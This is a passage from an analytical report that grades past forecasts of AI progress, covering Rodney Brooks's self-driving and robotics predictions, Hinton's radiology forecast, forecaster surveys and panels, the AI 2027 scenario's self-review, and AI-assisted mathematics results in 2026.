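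The format of Brooks's predictions makes some of them very easy to get right. All 18 of his predictions about cars give a year before which something will not happen, and only one also gives a "by" date. The other 17 can fail only if the technology arrives early, so somebody who expected no progress at all would have scored just as well on them. The State of AI team also earned a hit by predicting that self-driving cars would stay mostly in research. But in January 2018 the car industry expected the opposite and readers called Brooks a pessimist, so his "no earlier than" predictions were much bolder then than they look now.

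A few of his other predictions carried no risk. For example, he predicted academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, "BY 2017". That deadline had passed when he published the list, and he commented beside the prediction that this was already happening.

The 2021 scorecard dates the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city "NET 2022", but both 2026 versions have "NET 2021". Brooks writes that he has never altered the date column, so the difference is probably a copying error, and it doesn't change his verdict.

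#### Was Waymo early?

One of Rodney Brooks's car predictions is clearly wrong on an ordinary reading. He predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would arrive in a major American city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. But instead of colouring the prediction red, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like the one he predicted but differ from what companies had promised.

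Brooks objects that people help the cars. Waymo's remote staff can tell a stuck car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent help requests at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks also complains that Waymo rarely drops him at his house.

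Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. According to California data for the third quarter, they stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles and about four times per hundred rides. That count may leave out requests that staff answer without the car stopping, but the gap between the two rates is very wide. A service that needs help this rarely is close enough to what Brooks described that the prediction should count as a miss.

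Brooks was more flexible about his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help, then declared himself right 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026 and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. But Waymo already had about 15 cities by October, so it would need to grow only a little more than threefold to reach 50. Brooks will very probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

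#### Language models and robots

Brooks says "No and yes" when addressing whether he saw large language models coming. In his 2018 list, he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on work that somebody had already published. Language models became the big thing in 2023, and they use the transformer, a network design introduced in a June 2017 paper. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models. As late as the start of 2023, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

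Brooks counts this prediction as correct, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would say the next thing beyond deep learning has not arrived.

His worst misjudgement was about the AI advances of 2020. In the 2021 scorecard he called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, one of the year's "overhyped stupidities", and doubted that anyone would remember 2020's advances in AI thirty years later. GPT-3 was the direct ancestor of ChatGPT. AlphaFold 2, also from 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His remarks were comments rather than dated predictions, so they aren't in the tables and he never marked them wrong in a yearly review.

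He is also sometimes too hard on himself. He had expected conversational agents with long-term context by 2025, and in January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because language models keep no lasting memory of their own. But ChatGPT has stored notes about its users between conversations since 2024, so a lenient grader could have counted the prediction as correct.

Brooks's predictions have held up best on robots, his own field. He said that before 2028 no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house, or help elderly people with several physical tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. By July 2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. If anything, he was too optimistic, since he thought laboratories might demonstrate the parcel robot as early as 2025. Brooks fiercely criticizes the humanoid robots that are attracting investors, but he has a commercial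 interest, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots.

He concludes that, overall, the predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic. That fits robots and electric cars, but not driverless taxis or language models, the two areas where AI moved fastest.

In July 2026 Brooks retired the original tables because few dates remained and the technologies had developed in directions nobody expected. He first graded seven predictions early, for dates from 2026 to 2028, leaving 19 open, which he will mention when their dates come up. The yearly reviews will continue alongside five new predictions for the decade to 2036, none with its own date. One is that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. That will be much harder to grade than "NET 2028" (no earlier than 2028), since Brooks will have to decide what counts as pathetic.

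### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in November 2021 and the ten-year deadline passed last month.

The forecast that AI would read scans better than radiologists is a claim about what AI can do. The advice to stop training radiologists depends on a claim about AI's effect on jobs, that hospitals would soon need far fewer of them.

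The capability half of Hinton's forecast looked promising for a while. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had beaten six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). But in September 2021, two months before Hinton's deadline, Freeman and colleagues reviewed the field in the *BMJ*. In the large studies that compared AI with the doctors' original decisions, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The five-year forecast was therefore wrong even for mammograms, one of the most heavily studied kinds of scan.

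AI has become much more useful since then. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI sorted the images by risk and only the riskiest went to two readers. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, but the trial didn't test AI alone.

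General-purpose models started further behind. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult cases released in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best AI model 30%. Two months later, a newer model reached 51%, ahead of the trainee radiologists' 45%. At that pace, models may have overtaken the specialists during 2026. The ten-year version of the capability claim was therefore much closer to the truth than the five-year version.

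AI did not replace radiologists as predicted. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which the American College of Radiology set up, counted about 30,700 radiologists providing care under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, in 2014 and about 36,000 in 2023, a rise of 17%. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

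Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened an existing shortage in American hospitals. At roughly 1,000 new trainees a year, a five-year halt would have left the country with about 5,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of one in seven.

### Why both took so long

The two cases have little in common technically, but similar obstacles delayed both.

Rare situations are one difficulty for self-driving cars. Brooks describes a Waymo on his steep street trying three times to squeeze past a delivery truck whose driver was unloading a nine-foot-long pallet. Brooks stood in the road to stop it. A human driver would have understood what was happening and turned round. A large fleet meets unusual scenes every day, even though any particular one is rare.

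Rarity also makes safety hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If $p$ is the chance of a death per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-pn}$, and setting that to 5% gives

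$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, so no company could have provided this proof by the promised dates. At its recent pace in California alone, Waymo would drive the required 275 million miles in about two years. Companies can prove safety claims sooner with data on minor collisions, which are far more common. Waymo's collision rate in California fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter.

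Medical AI has a similar problem. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained to spot pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. It had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

Regulators can also take back permission. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, which the department called an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company paused freeway rides everywhere. American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, so even a perfect program couldn't replace the doctor unless the law changed.

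Companies are also cautious because they become liable for mistakes when they replace a worker with a machine. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM closed the service 14 months later. Human drivers cause deaths every day, but other drivers are still allowed on the road. Hospitals face a milder form of this problem. A patient can sue a radiologist who signs a report that misses a tumour, but it is less clear who would pay if a program had signed it.

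Jobs also consist of many tasks. Dhanoa and colleagues followed radiologists at three hospitals for a study published in 2013 and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, performing procedures and teaching. If AI cut the time spent reading images by 44%, the same proportion by which it cut the number of readings in the Swedish trial, radiologists would save about 16% of their working time (0.44 × 36%). Hospitals could fill that time by ordering more scans. Taxi drivers also do more than drive. Waymo, for example, has had to pay people to shut car doors.

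In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues more generally that people go wrong when they apply the speed of one process to another. Research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, while hype spreads much faster. Large-scale use takes another twenty years or more after the demonstrations, even for software, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of today's Waymos in 2012.

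Brooks's argument fits cars and radiology well, but he is too confident about software. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he called it the "this time is different mistake". Yet coding agents were drafting a large share of GitHub's pull requests less than two years after Claude Code launched. A programmer can install an agent in minutes, and a bad change is usually easy to undo before it hurts anybody. That suggests the long delays come mainly from physical equipment and the harm that mistakes can do, and that other office work could change faster than driving did.

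### Is a late prediction a wrong one?

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. People who believed in self-driving cars can make the same argument more strongly, since millions of passengers now ride without a driver. Brooks, the best-known sceptic, expected in 2018 that a service like Waymo's would arrive no earlier than 2032, so by that measure the optimists were more accurate than he was.

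The reply is fair as far as the technology goes, and it is a good reason not to treat a missed deadline as evidence that something will never happen. In January 2025 Brooks set a new test for Waymo. He thought that if it could not expand quickly, with profitability in sight, within two years, large-scale use of self-driving cars would be "dead for at least a decade or two" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Nearly two years later, Waymo is still some way from making a profit, but the idea isn't dead. The company has raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion.

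Most people used the original predictions to make decisions that depended on timing. Ford and GM spent billions on driverless taxis and gave up before the market arrived, so being right about the direction did not help them. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's prediction gave up a career that would have started around 2022, during a shortage of radiologists. Even if AI replaces radiologists in 2040, that student would have had 18 years of well-paid work.

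## Forecasters who gave numbers: surveys, panels and the AI 2027 scenario

Most of the forecasters discussed so far were selling AI, robots or advice, and very few gave probabilities. Over the same years, several research groups asked hundreds or thousands of people fixed questions about AI that called for numerical answers, and later checked some of those answers. Few of these people had a product to promote, so their errors give some idea of how hard these years were to predict.

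### 421 forecasters on 2025

Around the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 entries. The table compares the median (middle) forecast with what happened. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

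| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
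| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some people forecast from the older scores and others from the newer ones.

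Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right, except for Cybench. At the time it put the OSWorld score at 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Against the corrected score, the OSWorld forecast was almost 13 points too low. Two of the five forecasts, Cybench and OSWorld, therefore clearly underestimated progress, while the SWE-bench forecast overestimated it by seven points.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

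Some of the people who guessed too low on Cybench, a hacking test, ignored the trend in earlier scores. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The worst error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which was too low.

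#### Probabilities and ranges

The survey also asked for some probabilities, which the Brier score can grade. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to act without human control) and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average score is

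$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

That is no better than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its ratings in April 2025, so nobody can grade the question about it.

More than a third of respondents to the benchmark questions also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the answer.

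| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% of 146 |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% of 149 |
| OSWorld | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% of 132 |
| Public concern | 73.0% of 111 |
| Cybench | 70.0% of 130 |
| Revenue | 57.7% of 111 |

Across all seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to 80%. The respondents were clearly overconfident only about revenue, Cybench and, to a lesser extent, public concern. However, people who added a range may have thought harder about their answers than those who didn't.

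#### Who answered

AI Digest recruited most of its forecasters through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 421 forecasters, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

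The group overestimated public concern about AI, which Epoch AI compares to technologists' habit of overrating the importance of technology. But it underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, even though such a group might be expected to overestimate AI in the short term. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. People's long-term views on AI seem to have been a poor guide to how well they could forecast the next year.

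### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a detailed story. In it, companies automate programming and then AI research, which leads during 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The story includes many figures with dates, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. In the project's February 2026 review, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the figures for 2025.

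They did not count hits and misses. They asked how fast the real world was moving compared with the story, so a pace of 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 that they take twice as long. In its simplest form, the measure for one prediction is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the change takes in the scenario}}{\text{time it takes in reality}}$$

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace (2/6, or 0.33).

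OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on this test.

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose about 65% as their headline figure for the pace, based on averages over categories of prediction that ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their choice of a lower figure makes their self-grading more believable. As of July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

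The advantage of this measure is that it tells a reader what to do with the remaining dates. If the pace stays the same, then

$$\text{real date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{scenario date} - \text{April 2025}}{\text{pace}}$$

The scenario appeared 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of its predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, so a takeoff at the start of 2027 moves to December 2027, and one at the end of 2027 moves to mid-2029. This is how the authors get their revised range of late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the range is August 2027 to December 2028.

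The exact dates are hard to trust because they rely on a single average, while progress ran at a third of the expected speed on some predictions and faster than expected on others. The pace may also change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for that they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Two of their grades also depend heavily on the starting point. Their published graph of how long a coding task AI can complete contained an error. AI progressed at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the original graph and 1.04 times when measured against the corrected one. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research fell behind schedule mainly because they decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

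The parts of the story without numbers are harder to grade. The authors consider most of them on pace, including the prediction that personal-assistant agents would appear in mid-2025 but "struggle to get widespread usage". That prediction was right, and it was better than Sam Altman's forecast for 2025. But many of the predictions without numbers are about as vague as Toews's, and a friendly reader could find support for most of them.

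*AI 2027* counts as an extreme forecast, and most of its figures for 2025 came true late or not at all. But its revenue forecast was too low. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in these fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments on a wide range of subjects. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions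 had an answer.

The results on AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
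| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' is 0.84.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, so the AI results don't mean that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting. The participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology either, because both groups expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The four AI results are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same surge in language models produced all of them.

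The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule, although they did far better than a sample of the educated public. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical member's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

Most of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favours such rules.

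### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts new questions about AI to roughly the same people every month, so that researchers can follow how opinions change. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry (about a fifth), 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so most were not AI specialists in the technical sense.

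*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. But nearly all the forecasts were much more modest than those of AI company leaders.

Most LEAP questions are still open, but several early ones already have an answer because AI passed the forecast level before the deadline. The table combines the panel's own figures with others from a comparison by Benjamin Todd, a panel member.

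| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person needs | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
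| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or gives substantial help | Experts: 10% by 2027 | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the median, so the experts saw an even chance of AI reaching each score. It comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes the problems as undergraduate-level. Epoch AI says only about a quarter of them are that easy, and another quarter are research-level. If the experts also thought the problems were undergraduate-level, they should have expected higher scores.

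Todd blames part of his own error on reading percentages wrongly. A rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Near the top of the scale, doubling no longer makes sense, and statisticians use the log-odds instead:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 during 2025, from 2% to 40.7%. At the same rate, it would have reached 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

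That makes the result look easy to predict, but the forecast depends on the starting point. If the year began with o3's 24%, the rise during 2025 was only 0.78, and the same method gives 55% for September. Somebody extending the trend at the end of 2025 could have justified either number. Todd describes the same difficulty in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

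### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The respondents are researchers who have recently published at the main AI conferences. They numbered 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the method for the two middle surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 and received answers from 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI would not dominate the replies. Only about 10% of the respondents had thought "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The respondents are therefore a very different group from AI Digest's,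 and their views are closer to those of the average AI researcher. Researchers in industry were less likely to answer than those at universities.

Survey respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person answers questions on a few tasks, giving three pairs of a year and a probability.

#### Good in 2016, bad in 2022

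In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys on 32 tasks. The 2016 group did very well. Of the 12 tasks he could grade, AI managed six earlier than the group's median forecast, and the other six either later or not yet. The group correctly predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023.

The 2022 group answered the same questions and did badly. By June 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks, all earlier than the group expected, and the group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. Three had been achieved before the survey took place. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more tasks a few months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between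 four and ten years.

Alexander's grading is a little unfair to the 2022 group because none of its median dates fell before 2024, so in June 2023 a task could be early but not yet late. Even so, the researchers seriously misjudged their uncertainty. Eight of the 32 tasks came very early, and no more than about three should have come that early if they had judged it well.

Alexander suggests that people answer such questions with an interval that sounds reasonable, whatever the year, so something that seems hard but not impossible is always about six years away. The survey data partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, half the shift expected if they had always given the same interval. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because its usual intervals happened to fit the years that followed.

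Their answers also change with the wording. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The equivalent date for all occupations was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and her colleagues cannot explain the gap, and they warn that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

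#### A famous mathematics problem by 2054

The 2023 survey added a task in which an AI would be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and have to "solve one without more input from humans". VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported a forecast of 27 years for this task, or 2050.

According to Todd, the median in the late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 respondents was about 2054. The date seems to have moved four years further away during a year in which AI became much better at mathematics, though the two figures may summarise the answers in different ways. The new date was about 30 years after the survey, which matches Platt's law, an old joke mentioned by Alexander that forecasters always expect human-level AI in about 30 years.

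### The mathematics of 2026

AI reached this milestone about 28 years before the researchers' date.

In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) wrote that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals, and that no earlier AI proof had "come close to that". An AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. In August an internal OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate. Mathematicians had sought one for about 30 years.

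Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. This Millennium Prize problem concerns whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions.

Specialists were as surprised as the forecasters. When OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The mathematician Tim Santens wrote there that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction".

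Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

#### How to settle a 17-million-line proof

Usually, experts need months or years to check a proof of this importance. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, which a computer can check, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what had to be true:

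- The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had checked the wording long before, because it was already part of Lean's standard mathematics library.
- The code runs without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is the same as the one in the library. Two independent tools compared them.
- Each logical step is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

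Rubinstein repeated the checks on a university's computers (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers. After two days it was 265 pages long and still relied on the computer proof for the central inequality, so understanding the argument will take people much longer than verifying it did.

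This prediction had the least ambiguous outcome of any in this report, because no committee had to decide whether an event was "meaningful" or a use of AI was "at scale".

#### Did AI do it alone?

Alpöge worked with Claude, so a strict grader could say that this proof had human input and doesn't fit the survey question's wording. The Navier–Stokes solution fits it better. AI has also solved smaller problems. In May 2026, mathematicians and physicists collected 49 unsolved problems and rated their importance in advance. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the autumn AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five.

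The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the researchers' error look even larger, because a task is feasible once a laboratory could do it within a year. If a laboratory solved such a problem in September 2026, the task was feasible by September 2025, about nine months after the researchers put it 30 years away.

Each researcher also gave a probability for earlier dates, and a few may have thought 2026 quite possible, which the median doesn't show. LEAP's experts did better, giving 10% by 2027 for a Brier score of 0.81, but their question was easier because AI could qualify by helping a human mathematician. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which scores 0.86, and calls this "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

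According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, AI can solve about 90% of well-defined research problems that already have an answer, but people and AI together had solved only ten of the 49 open ones, or 20%. They solved 6 of the 22 problems rated "moderately interesting", 2 of the 18 at the next level up, and 1 of the 3 rated as breakthroughs, though three problems are too few to draw conclusions about difficulty.

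A prediction about AI and "open problems" should say how old and how famous the problem must be. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 reports of AI use on such problems up to August 2026. The year the problem was posed is known for 329 of them. Only 68 of those problems dated from before 1990, and 36 were from 2026. The oldest problem on its list of full solutions is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which was posed in 1913 and proved by Trygve Nagell in 1948, so AI can only have proved it again or checked the proof.

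### Which group came closest

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd found almost nobody who had foreseen the progress in mathematics, apart from Eric Schmidt.

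The institute's 2022 tournament supports the first part of this ranking, since the experts gave AI's achievements two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The AI Impacts surveys complicate the ranking, because the researchers who should know most about AI made one of the worst forecasts. Expertise seems to have helped less than having thought about the question, and most of the survey respondents had not thought about it much.

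The evidence about company leaders is weaker. The panels answered the same questions in the same format, but the leaders made their remarks in interviews and on blogs, so Todd had to choose which ones to count and interpret them. The leaders would look worse if he had counted only Musk. Todd has also argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to like the result, although he is open about his own errors. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

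A more basic problem is that all the groups' forecasts covered the same 18 months, when AI advanced faster than nearly everyone expected. In such a period, those who expect the most progress will look the most accurate, whether or not they understand the field. In 2018, when car companies were promising robotaxis at scale within a year or two, the same test would have ranked company leaders last.

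The ranking also depends on the questions, since most of Todd's examples are benchmark scores and revenue. But most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

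## Which kinds of claim fail most often

A forecaster's record depends heavily on which questions they answer, so the table below compares the predictions themselves. It pools 120 from the cases above: 69 from the State of AI Report, 14 from Gartner, ten from Toews, ten from Forrester, Deloitte and SiliconANGLE combined, Amodei's 90% forecast, seven forecasts by other executives and OpenAI, seven promises about self-driving cars, and Hinton's two claims about radiologists.

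| Kind of claim | Checked | Hits | Partials | Late hits | Other misses | Unresolvable | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 26 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Too soon |
| Adoption | 38 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 9 | Too much use |
| Effect | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | Too much change |
| Event | 45 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 16 | 0 | The event did not happen |
| Total | 120 | 37 | 20 | 6 | 44 | 13 | |

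The sample was not chosen at random. Many of these predictions are famous because they were bold, and one team made 38 of the 45 event claims. The table leaves out the surveys and *AI 2027* because most of their forecasts are numbers, which can be more or less accurate rather than simply right or wrong. It also leaves out Brooks's list, which mostly says what will not happen before a certain year, and the collections by Taylor and Marcus, because most of their claims have no individual verdict above.

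The table uses the stricter, regraded verdicts for the State of AI predictions and counts Toews's robotaxi prediction as a partial. In 2021 the State of AI team predicted that Anthropic would become "a third pole of AGI research" and graded this a miss a year later. The table instead counts it as a late hit because Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies.

Some claims could go in more than one row. The table counts claims about the popularity of AI-made songs, films, games and apps as adoption, and claims about the training of a model of a stated size as events. Moving either group to another row changes each hit rate by at most four percentage points.

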